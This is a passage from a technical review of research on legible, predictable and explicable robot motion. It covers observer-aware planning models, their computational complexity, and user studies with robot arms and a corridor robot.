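- **Legibility.** The reward is the distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true goal, with a minus sign. With two goals, the robot loses 0.71 at each step while she is undecided and 0.14 once she is 90% sure.
- **Explicability.** The types include a robot that acts at random, which is the "something else" hypothesis from the discussion of the observer model. The reward is the probability of this type, with a minus sign, so the robot tries to look as if it has some purpose.
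- **Predictability.** One option is to keep the ordinary reward, because the 2013 definition makes the most efficient behaviour the most predictable. Another is to follow Fisac and colleagues and treat every possible trajectory as a type, but the number of types then grows exponentially.

The legibility reward is a sum over steps, not an average, so the robot gains nothing by lingering after the observer has understood. Under the 2013 definition, lingering can raise the score.

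In one example, a robot stacks lettered blocks to spell either ARMS or RAMS, and each block it puts down has a 10% chance of falling. The efficient first move is to lift the S out of the way, but this suits both words, so it doesn't show which one the robot is spelling. The most legible policy first puts the R on the A, which makes RAMS harder to spell than ARMS. In another example, a car approaches a crossing, and a pedestrian does not know whether the car has detected her. The legible policy is to brake at once and stop completely. If she knows that the car has detected her but doesn't know how close she is to the crossing, a car that has time to pass first should speed up, because speeding up would be pointless if it had to stop for her.

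A designer can also add rewards together. In a maze with two goals, the legible robot makes a detour to show which one it is not heading for. When Miura and Zilberstein add the explicability reward, the detour becomes smaller, because a robot that wanders too far starts to look random. The added reward limits the detour as the trust region does, but without a fixed limit on cost.

### What the choice of reward does to the difficulty

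Standard methods solve an ordinary MDP quickly because the best action depends only on the current state. In an observer-aware MDP, the best action also depends on the observer's beliefs, which depend on the whole history. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Miura and Zilberstein prove that, for an observer who uses Bayes' rule, deciding whether a policy can reach a given value within a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and nobody knows a fast method for solving them. The policy problem remains NP-hard even if actions never fail and the robot must always do the same thing in the same state. A full model in which robot and observer reason about each other is even harder,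 and Miura and Zilberstein avoid it by assuming, among other things, that the observer only watches and that the robot knows how she forms her beliefs.

In their tests, an exact search failed to solve some legibility problems within an hour. A method based on random simulations did better. It improved on the ordinary policy in every problem but one, where the ordinary policy was already the best. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) makes the problem smaller by rounding the observer's beliefs to points on a regular grid.

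Another solution is to simplify the observer. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes policy-legible MDPs, in which the reward measures how clearly a single action in a single state indicates the goal, so ordinary methods work again. But this reward does not account for what the observer has already learned, and neither does the score that Liu and colleagues use for a joystick-controlled arm.

Predictability can be simplified with less loss. Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, argue that observers cannot foresee a whole trajectory when chance affects it. They ask her for only the next action. At each step she picks the action she thinks most likely, choosing at random if several tie, and the reward is

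(probability that her guess is right) − 1

The total reward is the negative of the expected number of wrong guesses the observer makes. She already knows the goal and has nothing to learn from the history, so her guess depends only on the current state and the problem is an ordinary MDP. The planner first plans as the observer imagines the robot would, then plans again to minimise her wrong guesses.

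Under this definition, equally short paths can also differ in how predictable they are. Suppose the robot has to cross an open room diagonally, three steps to the right and three up, and can take any of 20 shortest paths. If it alternates between right and up, the observer makes 2.5 mistakes on average. If it goes straight to the far wall and follows it, she makes 1.5, because once the robot reaches the wall, each step has only one efficient move.

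The observer also makes 1.5 mistakes on average if the robot takes a corridor that is two steps longer. She is certain to be wrong when the robot enters it and has an even chance of being wrong at the next cell, where turning back would be as short as going on. After that she is always right, however long the corridor is. The robot should therefore prefer the corridor to any room that is more than three steps across in both directions. Lepers and colleagues found this preference in their simulations. In one maze, the predictable robot took 17 steps instead of 15 and reduced the expected number of mistakes from 2.9 to 1.5.

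They tested the method with 20 people, who pressed an arrow key before each move to predict where the robot would go. One person's answers were too slow to include. The table gives the average number of mistakes, totalled over the six smaller mazes and separately for the largest.

| How the robot moved | Six smaller mazes | Largest maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the most efficient moves | 19.3 | 12.8 |
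| Efficient moves, with ties always broken the same way | 7.1 | 10.1 |
| Planned to be predictable | 8.0 | 2.3 |

In the smaller mazes, a consistent habit worked slightly better than planning, because people soon noticed it. Lepers and colleagues designed the largest maze to make such habits unhelpful, so that maze favors planning. People also tended to make mistakes when the predictable robot changed direction, even where the model left no doubt about the next move. They seem to expect a robot to keep going straight, which neither this model nor the basic observer model for motion takes into account.

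### Observers who see only part of what happens

In their 2025 paper on partial observability, Lepers and colleagues extend the framework to an observer who sees the robot only in some places. She keeps a belief about the robot's location and updates it with each observation, including the observation that the robot is out of sight. What she tries to infer may now change from step to step, so the framework covers both legibility and predictability. The decision problem remains PSPACE-complete.

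They define two kinds of predictability. Under action predictability, the observer guesses the robot's next action, and under state predictability, she guesses the state that action will lead to. The two differ when outcomes are uncertain. On a slippery floor, she may be sure that the robot will move forward but not how far it will slide. In a maze from the 2024 paper, one corridor was slippery and another dry, and both took the same time on average. The robot that maximised action predictability had no preference between them, and the one that maximised state predictability chose the dry corridor.

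State predictability can rate a robot that does nothing above one that tries to do its job. Suppose an action finishes the job with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing. The observer's best guess at each step is that nothing will change. That guess will eventually be wrong once if the robot keeps trying, but never if the robot deliberately does nothing. Lepers and colleagues point out that a small penalty for each step fixes this.

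Hidden areas give the robot similar opportunities. In a maze of mostly hidden corridors, with no penalty for each step, the planner for action predictability sent the robot to a hidden spot and never to its goal. The observer was wrong about where the robot was but kept correctly guessing that its next action would be "down".

Their legibility maze has three possible goals and a single visible row of cells. A robot bound for the left goal avoids the nearest visible cell, which would suggest the middle goal, and appears at the left end of the row. It then returns to that cell several times before it finishes. Each visit makes the modelled observer more certain of the goal, which reduces the penalty at every remaining step, so the visits are worthwhile only when the goal is still far away. The total penalty, including the penalty for moving, is 3.59, compared with 4.12 for the shortest path.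 A person who saw a robot appear, vanish and reappear at the same spot might well think it was stuck. Lepers and colleagues tested this only in simulation.

### One word, several definitions

In *Explicability?* (November 2018), Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues tried to organize the vocabulary. They call a plan legible if it reduces ambiguity about the goal. When the observer knows the goal, a plan is predictable if it reduces ambiguity about the plan, and explicable if it is close to what the observer expects.

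Under these definitions, an explicable plan can be unpredictable. In an open room, every shortest path is explicable, but an observer cannot tell which one the robot will take. A predictable plan can also be inexplicable. A robot with an arm sticking out may take a longer route to avoid scraping a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm finds the route odd, even if she can predict the rest of it from the first step.

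This scheme agrees with the 2013 paper about legibility but not quite about predictability. The 2013 paper defines predictable motion as motion that matches what an observer expects, given the goal, which is almost exactly how Chakraborti and colleagues define explicability. They nevertheless list the paper under predictability. In their scheme, explicability and predictability coincide if the observer expects one particular motion, as when a hand reaches for a bottle across an empty table. They differ when several plans are equally good, which is common in planning with discrete steps.

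Researchers define "explicability" in different ways. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) bases it on whether people can label the robot's actions with the tasks they belong to, and predictability on whether they can also label the next task. Chakraborti and colleagues object that someone may understand what each action is for without having expected the plan. Miura and Zilberstein call behaviour explicable if it does not look random, whichever goal it serves.

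"Plan legibility" is the most confusing term. Chakraborti and colleagues use it for clarity about goals, but their survey also includes work that uses it for what they call predictability. In that sense, the plans consistent with the observations all closely resemble one another. To tell which meaning is intended, a reader has to check whether the observer knows the goal.

| Term | What the observer knows | What she infers or judges |
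|---|---|---|
| Legibility (2013 and most later work) | The candidate goals and the motion so far | The goal |
| Predictability (2013) | The goal | The whole motion, before it begins |
| t-predictability | The goal and the first t actions | All the remaining actions |
| Action or state predictability | The goal and what she can see of the robot | The next action or state |
| Explicability (Chakraborti and colleagues) | The goal and the plan | Whether the plan is one she would expect |
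| Explicability (Miura and Zilberstein) | The candidate goals and the behaviour so far | Whether the robot has any of these goals or is acting at random |
| "Plan legibility" in some planning papers | The goal and some observations | The plan |

Definitions that agree in words can differ in how they are calculated. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning around people, defines predictability as inversely proportional to the number of ways the observer thinks the plan could continue. In the example with the mug and the glasses, the remaining items can be taken in two orders whichever item the robot takes first, so a plain count gives both beginnings the same score. The count favours starting with a glass only if the observer ignores inefficient continuations. Fisac and colleagues' formula separates efficient continuations from inefficient ones by weighting each by its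 cost.

The disagreement is more about names than mathematics. Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) show that legibility, explicability and predictability all follow as special cases of one Bayesian model of the observer.

### Legible plans from standard planners

Most of these methods need a purpose-built planner. Persiani and Hellström use existing planners, which read problems written in PDDL, a standard language for listing each action's preconditions and effects. They use "legibility" in the 2013 sense, in which the observer tries to infer the goal. Their work probably dates from about August 2021, when they accessed its software according to their own copy of the paper, though another copy gives the access date as October 2026.

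Their method has four steps:

1. A planner produces up to 200 different plans that reach the true goal.
2. For each plan, each point along it and each candidate goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the actions seen so far. The method divides the cost of the cheapest plan without that requirement by the cost of this one. The ratio R is 1 if the actions are efficient for that goal, and lower if they are not.
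3. The probability of the actions, given the goal, is proportional to exp(R/τ), where τ sets how much the observer tolerates inefficiency. Bayes' rule then gives the goal posterior.
4. The method averages legibility over all the steps, subtracts a weight times the plan's length, and picks the plan with the highest result.

The second step is slow. With 200 plans of 15 steps and four goals, it requires 12,000 calls to the planner.

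Using a ratio instead of a difference makes the observer less sure after a wasteful detour. In an earlier example, the direct path to either bottle was 10 units long, and the hand's motion so far implied a total of 11 for the right bottle and 13 for the left. With ratios and τ = 0.1, the observer is 80% sure of the right bottle. If the hand had wasted another 16 units on the way, the totals would be 27 and 29, and she would be only 56% sure. Dragan and Srinivasa's observer, who uses the difference, would be 88% sure in both cases. The ratio seems closer to how people react, although this observer still never considers a goal outside her list.

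Persiani and Hellström also separate the robot's knowledge from the observer's. In their example, a scout robot searches a building for survivors while a commander outside follows it on a map without obstacles. The robot uses its own map to compute the cost of its plans and the commander's map to compute their legibility. It crosses rough ground to stay away from rooms it is not heading for, and the commander sees only a clear route.

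The method was tested on ten problems in each of nine standard domains. The table gives results for six of these domains when the observer sees every action. In each cell, the first number is the legibility of the chosen plan divided by that of the lowest-cost plan, and the second is the same ratio for plan length.

| Domain | No weight on length | Weight of 0.01 | Weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
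| Logistics | 3.08 / 3.21 | 1.43 / 1.17 | 1.06 / 1.01 |
| Blocks | 2.44 / 6.24 | 1.24 / 2.54 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Ferry | 1.58 / 1.30 | 1.16 / 1.08 | 1.02 / 1.02 |
| Campus | 1.32 / 1.10 | 1.26 / 1.10 | 1.08 / 1.03 |
| Grid | 1.03 / 1.35 | 1.00 / 1.22 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Intrusion | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The trade-off between legibility and efficiency varies even more than it did for reaching. On the campus problems, plans that are 10% longer are 32% more legible, but on the grid problems, plans that are 35% longer are only 3% more legible. In the blocks and logistics domains, the planner can keep raising the score by repeating loops of actions, so without a weight on length, some plans become several times longer than necessary. A weight of 0.1 removes nearly all the gain in legibility along with the extra length. No single weight suits every domain, so a designer would have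 to tune it for each one.

Searching more plans has a similar drawback. When length has no weight, searching 200 plans instead of 100 raises the average legibility ratio across domains from 1.43 to 1.54, but also raises the length ratio from 1.47 to 2.09.

When the simulated observer loses 80% of the information about the actions, the gain falls from 3.08 to 1.15 in the logistics domain but rises from 1.00 to 1.16 in the intrusion domain. Persiani and Hellström conclude that it is difficult to predict how legibility will behave on real data. Their scores are also hard to interpret because they come from cross-entropy, a logarithmic measure. A ratio of 3 does not mean that an observer is three times as likely to name the right goal. Persiani and Hellström leave to future work the question of whether people judge legibility as their model does.

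## Experiments in which people act alongside the robot

Most people in the studies so far watched a robot and answered questions about it. A person with her own task has to act on her guesses about the robot, and a wrong guess may slow her down or lead to a collision. Her task also determines what she needs to know. If a robot is fetching cups for her, she needs to know which cup it will pick up, and if it is coming towards her in a corridor, on which side it will pass.

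### Filling tea orders together

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 18 people filled tea orders with HERB, the two-armed robot from the 2013 study. HERB reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one before she could start gathering the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins.

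Each round had four orders. HERB took the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so people had to infer its goal only for the first and third orders. The front cups stood far apart, but the back cups stood close together and further from the robot, which made the third order ambiguous. The main results come from this third order.

HERB's motion was predictable, legible or "functional". Functional motion reaches the goal and avoids collisions but takes no account of an observer. Its planner samples arm positions at random and links them until they connect the start to the goal, so the paths can wander. Dragan and colleagues generated several such paths and used the one with the lowest legibility score. The results for functional motion therefore show how badly an ordinary planner can perform rather than its average performance. All the motions lasted equally long, so no type could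 do better just because the arm moved faster.

After a practice round with predictable motion, each participant worked with all three kinds of motion, in a sequence that varied between participants. Coordination time ran from the moment HERB started moving until the participant named the right cup or reached for its ingredients. It was 33% shorter with legible than with predictable motion (p = .01), and much longer with functional motion than with either (p < .0001). Seventeen of the 18 participants were quicker with legible than with predictable motion. On the first order, where the cups stood far apart, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as the definitions imply for an unambiguous scene.

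One participant noticed that HERB always took the cups in the same order. He was working with functional motion by then, but he still needed hardly any time to coordinate, since people who already know the robot's goal do not need legible motion to work it out.

People finished the third order only slightly sooner with legible than with predictable motion, and the difference was not significant (p = .27). Dragan, whose thesis gives the full results, saw in the videos that some participants guessed the cup early but then looked back at the robot to check, which slowed them down.

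The p-value may understate the evidence that legible motion reduces total time, though the saving was small. The reported degrees of freedom, 2 and 51, fit a test that treats the 54 trials as if 54 different people had done them. Such a test does not compare each person's own times under the different kinds of motion. Fifteen of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion, and if the two kinds of motion were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

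Twelve participants preferred the legible motion overall. It also scored significantly higher than predictable motion on a combined measure of which motion was fastest, easiest and preferred (p < .01). On the separate rating scales, people rated functional motion below both of the others on every scale, including fluency, trust and safety. Legible motion tended to score higher than predictable motion, especially on fluency, but none of those differences was significant, and people rated the two equally safe.

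### When legible motion feels predictable

Dragan and colleagues also asked people to rate how predictable each motion was, for instance whether it matched what they would have expected given the target cup. The researchers had expected predictable motion to score highest, but legible motion tended to score higher. Ratings of predictability and legibility had a correlation of 0.91 across all three kinds of motion. Some participants wrongly described the predictable reach as inefficient, or as heading for the other cup at first.

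Dragan and colleagues call this rationalisation. People found the legible motion easy to work with and concluded it was what they would have expected. In a follow-up, participants did not need to coordinate with the robot but had already seen an example of predictable motion, and 70% of them judged the predictable motion more predictable than the legible motion.

The 2013 definition of predictability concerns what an observer expects before the robot moves, but answers to a questionnaire after a shared task also reflect how well the task went. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to draw the path they expect before they see it, as the first study did. The result is still encouraging for designers, because it suggests that people who benefit from an exaggerated reach don't mind that it is unexpected.

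People also read intentions into the functional motion. Participants said that the robot was searching, was playing or was tricking them, and one participant preferred this motion to the other two types. Observers who look for a reason behind every movement will often find one, even when the motion comes from a planner that samples at random and has no such intentions.

Dragan and colleagues chose a short, artificial task to make motion matter. Dragan expects people to need legible motion less as they get used to a robot. She adds that some scenes would still be ambiguous, since even people, who know human motion well, exaggerate their movements for one another.

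### Correcting a robot's mistakes

A supervisor knows what the robot should do but not what it is about to do. If legible motion reveals the robot's goal early, it should help her notice a mistake early. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. They could take hold of the arm and redirect it whenever they wanted.

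Each person supervised 64 placements. A competent robot planned to succeed in 75% of them and an incompetent one in 25%. Half of the planned failures ended in a hole of the wrong colour, and the other half missed the holes and ended near the right one. The arm's motion was legible, predictable or illegible, where illegible motion first headed for holes that the robot did not intend to use. The two robots and three kinds of motion made six groups of ten people. The robot followed fixed plans and everyone received the full bonus, but the participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if more placements succeeded.

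| What Wang and colleagues predicted | What they reported |
|---|---|
| People correct a robot earlier if its motion is legible | No evidence either way |
| People correct a competent robot later | The opposite |
| People miss more necessary corrections with a competent robot | The opposite, but see below |
| People make more unnecessary corrections with an incompetent robot | The opposite, but see below |
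| Legible motion makes people more accurate about when to correct | No evidence either way |
| More precise corrections take more physical effort | A weak correlation in that direction |

People stepped in earlier when the robot was competent. With legible motion, they first took hold of the competent robot when an average of 16% of its path remained, and of the incompetent robot when only 4% remained. With predictable motion, the figures were 14% and 5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

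The accuracy results are less secure because the printed figures contradict one another. Wang and colleagues report that people missed 11.3% of necessary corrections with the incompetent robot and 2.8% with the competent one. The incompetent robot planned to fail 48 times and succeed 16 times. If people missed 11.3% of the failures, they left about 5.4 of them uncorrected, along with at most 16 successes. Failures should therefore make up at least a quarter of the uncorrected trials, but the reported share is 4.1%.

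Swapping the two measures removes the contradiction. If people missed 4.1% of the 48 failures, they left about two uncorrected, which is 11% of the trials in which they did not correct the robot. The same swap works for the competent robot. If Wang and colleagues mixed up the labels, people missed more necessary corrections with the competent robot (7.1%) than with the incompetent one (4.1%), as the hypothesis predicted.

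The figures for unnecessary corrections may have the same fault. According to the printed figures, people corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's successes and 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. Unnecessary corrections would then make up about a quarter of all corrections to the competent robot and under 1% of those to the incompetent one, yet the difference between these shares was apparently not significant.

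Legibility had no significant effect on any of the accuracy measures, and neither possible error affects this result. Wang and colleagues point out that groups of ten may have been too small to show an effect. Their timing analysis also treated every correction as independent, although each person made many.

The task may also explain the result. Most people stepped in near the end of the path, when the robot's goal is fairly clear however it moves. They had little reason to hurry, because the promised bonus depended on successful placements, not speed, whereas people in the tea study delayed their own work by waiting. Also, half of the failures were near misses, and a path that clearly leads towards the red hole doesn't show that the shape will land just beside it.

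### Learning from the moment of correction

A robot can also infer something about what a supervisor wants from when she steps in. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a neural network to predict when people would correct the robot arm. They used 3,585 corrections from 120 people and attribute this data to the 2025 study, but the paper on that study describes only 60 participants.

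The network received seven measurements of the robot's motion at each moment. One was Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score for the path so far, with path length as the cost C. Here the score is calculated for the goal the robot should have, so a low value means the robot seems to be heading somewhere else. The other six included the distance to the goal, how directly the robot was moving towards it, and how efficient its path was.

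To find out which measurements mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the network each time. They name four whose removal made the predictions worse for at least some corrections: efficiency, two measures of whether the robot was moving in the expected direction, and consistency of velocity. Legibility is not among them. Removing the distance to the goal improved most of the predictions.

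This result does not show that supervisors ignore legibility, because two of the measurements overlap. The efficiency measure tracks moment-to-moment changes in the cost of the path so far plus the cost of the best way to finish. The goal posterior inside the legibility score uses the same sum. Without the legibility score, the network can still get much of the same information from the efficiency measure.

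Adding the time of the grasp improved the robot's early estimate of the goal of a correction, which otherwise used only where the person had grasped the arm and which way she had first pushed it. The benefit disappeared when the data included corrections from the last tenth of the path. Timing also added nothing once the estimate included where she had let go, since people usually released the arm very close to the right hole.

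*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used the same data and the same seven measurements to learn how people value a robot's behaviour. The method turns each correction into comparisons by assuming that the behaviour got steadily worse as the correction approached, and that the corrected path was better than the one the robot had planned. One version predicted the time left before a correction with an average error of about 0.94 seconds.

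Legibility was again only one input, and Wang and Fitzgerald did not test its separate contribution, so neither of the 2026 papers provides evidence that the legibility score helps to interpret corrections. The second paper does show that most corrections came late. Only about a quarter were made in the first 90% of the planned path, and the paper includes only these 876.

### Showing the user what the robot has understood

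A person steering a robot arm with a joystick needs to know whether the robot has inferred her goal correctly, because she can safely let go only if it has. Liu and colleagues use their log-ratio measure to choose actions that show her the inferred goal. The ordinary version of their system moves straight towards the object it infers she wants.

They first tested the idea with 20 people who steered a dot across a screen towards one of two objects. The objects were about two degrees apart as seen from the starting point. The system paused halfway and asked users whether the robot had understood their intention and which object it had inferred. The table shows their answers for three weights on legibility, and ratings from 1 to 10 from separate trials.

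| | No legibility | Weight of 5 | Weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the robot's inferred goal correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Quality of collaboration | 4.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Without legible motion, people identified the robot's inferred goal about as often as they would by guessing. A moderate weight on legibility removed nearly all of that uncertainty. Doubling the weight made the motion seem more intuitive but did not improve the collaboration rating, and some participants found the robot too assertive. Users therefore may not want the motion that maximizes a legibility score.

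Liu and colleagues interpret the 38% as users failing to notice that the robot had inferred the right object, but they do not report how often it had done so by the halfway point. With the objects two degrees apart, a push towards one looks almost the same as a push towards the other, so the robot may often have been wrong. Legible motion would then also help by exposing a wrong guess early enough for the user to correct it, which is useful but is a separate matter from how well people read motion.

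Fifteen people then used a real six-joint arm to reach for one of two small boxes standing 8 centimetres apart. Each did ten trials, half with legible motion. Legible motion raised the average ratings for intuitiveness from 5.1 to 8.3 and for collaboration from 5.3 to 8.2. Average joystick effort fell by 27%, from 19.96 to 14.50 (p = .004), while average reach time rose by 12%, from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds (p < .001). The test statistic for time is zero, so no participant was faster on average with legible motion.

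In the screen study, effort was the average size of the joystick input at each moment, and the arm study appears to use the same measure. A longer trial with smaller inputs therefore reduces total work by less than the drop in average effort suggests. Multiplying average effort by average time gives 198 for the ordinary system and 161 for the legible one, a reduction of about 18%.

An extra 1.2 seconds per reach is a small drawback if steering is tiring, as it may be for people with motor impairments, for whom Liu and colleagues designed the system. They do not state whether any participants had such impairments. They also did not pause the real arm to ask what people had understood, because stopping it could have been unsafe. The arm study therefore does not directly show that people knew the robot's guess, although it does show less effort and higher ratings.

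The most important case is one in which the robot is confident but wrong, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge they did not evaluate. As the robot becomes confident and gets close to an object, the user's share of control falls from 60% to as little as 20%. If the robot is wrong, legible motion will show her the error sooner, but she will have less power to correct it.

### Destination or passing side

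In all of these tasks, the robot's motion showed people where its arm was going. People who meet a robot in a hallway usually need to know something other than its destination. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a corridor 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, putting stickers on a board at each end. A wheeled robot always drove in the opposite direction, so the two met head-on each time. Every participant did this with five versions of the robot's controller.

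The versions used the same basic controller but differed in what the robot tried to make clear:

- One signalled its destination, with the two ends of the corridor as the candidate goals.
- One signalled a passing side, which the experimenters had chosen at random and which stayed fixed during each encounter.
- One also signalled a passing side, but kept switching to the side that the person seemed less likely to take.
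- One used Social Momentum, an earlier method that watches how the person and the robot are moving around each other and reinforces whichever passing side is emerging.
- One had no legibility term and only avoided collisions on its way to the goal.

The main measure of coordination is how early an encounter was settled. At each moment, Goyal and colleagues calculated how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted the encounter as settled once that distance stayed above 0.8 metres, and recorded how long before the closest approach this happened. They also estimated the robot's share of the work of avoiding a collision. The table also gives people's ratings of the robot's competence on a nine-point scale.

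| What the robot signalled | Settled before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side (Social Momentum) | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| Passing side, fixed | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Passing side, adaptive | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

All three robots that signalled a side settled encounters significantly earlier than the other two. Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing, since the difference between 0.08 and 0.28 seconds was not significant.

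The robot always drove to the far end, so people knew its goal before it moved. As in the earlier corridor example, the efficient path was also the most informative, so the same motion was both legible and predictable.

The passing side, by contrast, stays ambiguous until the robot leaves the efficient line down the middle. Both cases use the same formula for the goal posterior, with different candidate goals. If a designer chooses the wrong candidates, the motion can get a high legibility score without providing any benefit.

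Signalling the destination may even have done harm. The robot that signalled its destination did significantly less of the avoiding than the one that signalled nothing, probably because the legibility term rewarded it for driving straight at its goal. People also changed speed most abruptly around it, and several complained that it ignored where they were or took the same path as they did.

### Reading the robot or being let past

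The participants also rated how quickly and accurately they could tell "where the robot wants to go", and their ratings did not differ significantly between the five versions. The wording may explain this, because participants always knew the robot's destination and could agree for every version if they thought the question was about that. Goyal and colleagues added the timing analysis after they found no difference in these ratings, so its results deserve more caution than those of a test planned in advance.

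The timing measure also has a weakness, because it depends on how both the person and the robot move. Goyal and colleagues interpret an early settlement as a sign that the person had understood which way the robot would pass. But if the robot moves well out of the way early, the predicted distance rises above 0.8 metres even if the person has understood nothing and keeps walking straight. The robots that signalled a side also did more of the avoiding, so they may have settled encounters earlier by yielding rather than by being easier to read.

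The robot with the fixed side helps to separate the two explanations because it did not adapt to the person. People passed on their preferred side in 81% of encounters when the robot signalled its destination, in 76% when it signalled nothing, and in close to half when it kept to a side chosen at random. This is good evidence that people changed course in response to the robot's motion, and they did so early enough to settle the encounter almost a second sooner than with no signal. The result doesn't show whether they inferred the robot's intention or just walked into the larger gap.

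In a hallway, people seem to value a robot that gives them the side they want more than one that only makes clear which side it will take. The fixed-side robot settled encounters much earlier than the robot with no signal, but people rated both equally competent on average. Only the two robots that adapted to the person scored significantly higher. One participant complained that the fixed-side robot "didn't adapt to my walking style".

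### Distracted pedestrians

In the second study, 45 other people did the same task while listening to a recorded passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. Goyal and colleagues compared three of the controllers and used the first study's participants as the undistracted group. The distracted group reported about twice as much mental demand and walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second compared with 1.11 for the undistracted group.

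| What the robot signalled | Settled early by, undistracted | Settled early by, distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side (Social Momentum) | 1.63 s | 2.35 s |
| Passing side, adaptive | 1.16 s | 1.78 s |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 0.81 s |

The order of the three controllers stayed the same, and all the differences between them in the distracted group were significant. People also walked more smoothly beside the Social Momentum robot than beside the one with no signal (p < .05). The times in the last column are higher, but the two groups took part in separate studies and slower walking lengthens every encounter, so the higher times do not mean that distraction helps people to read a robot.

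Goyal and colleagues predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones. They found no evidence that distraction changed the effect of legible motion on any measure. The distracted group's ratings of comfort, competence and effort did not differ significantly among the three robots.

The distraction may have left participants with attention to spare, since 91 per cent of them answered every question about the passage correctly and the robot drove at no more than 0.33 metres per second. The benefit would also persist under distraction if much of it came from the robot moving out of the way, which helps whether or not anyone is watching. A sharper test would be to stop the encounter partway and ask people on which side they expect the robot to pass.

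The study also leaves open whether a robot should signal more strongly to distracted people, as the observer model with an attention parameter implies. Goyal and colleagues plan to have the robot estimate a pedestrian's attention as it drives and adjust its motion to match.
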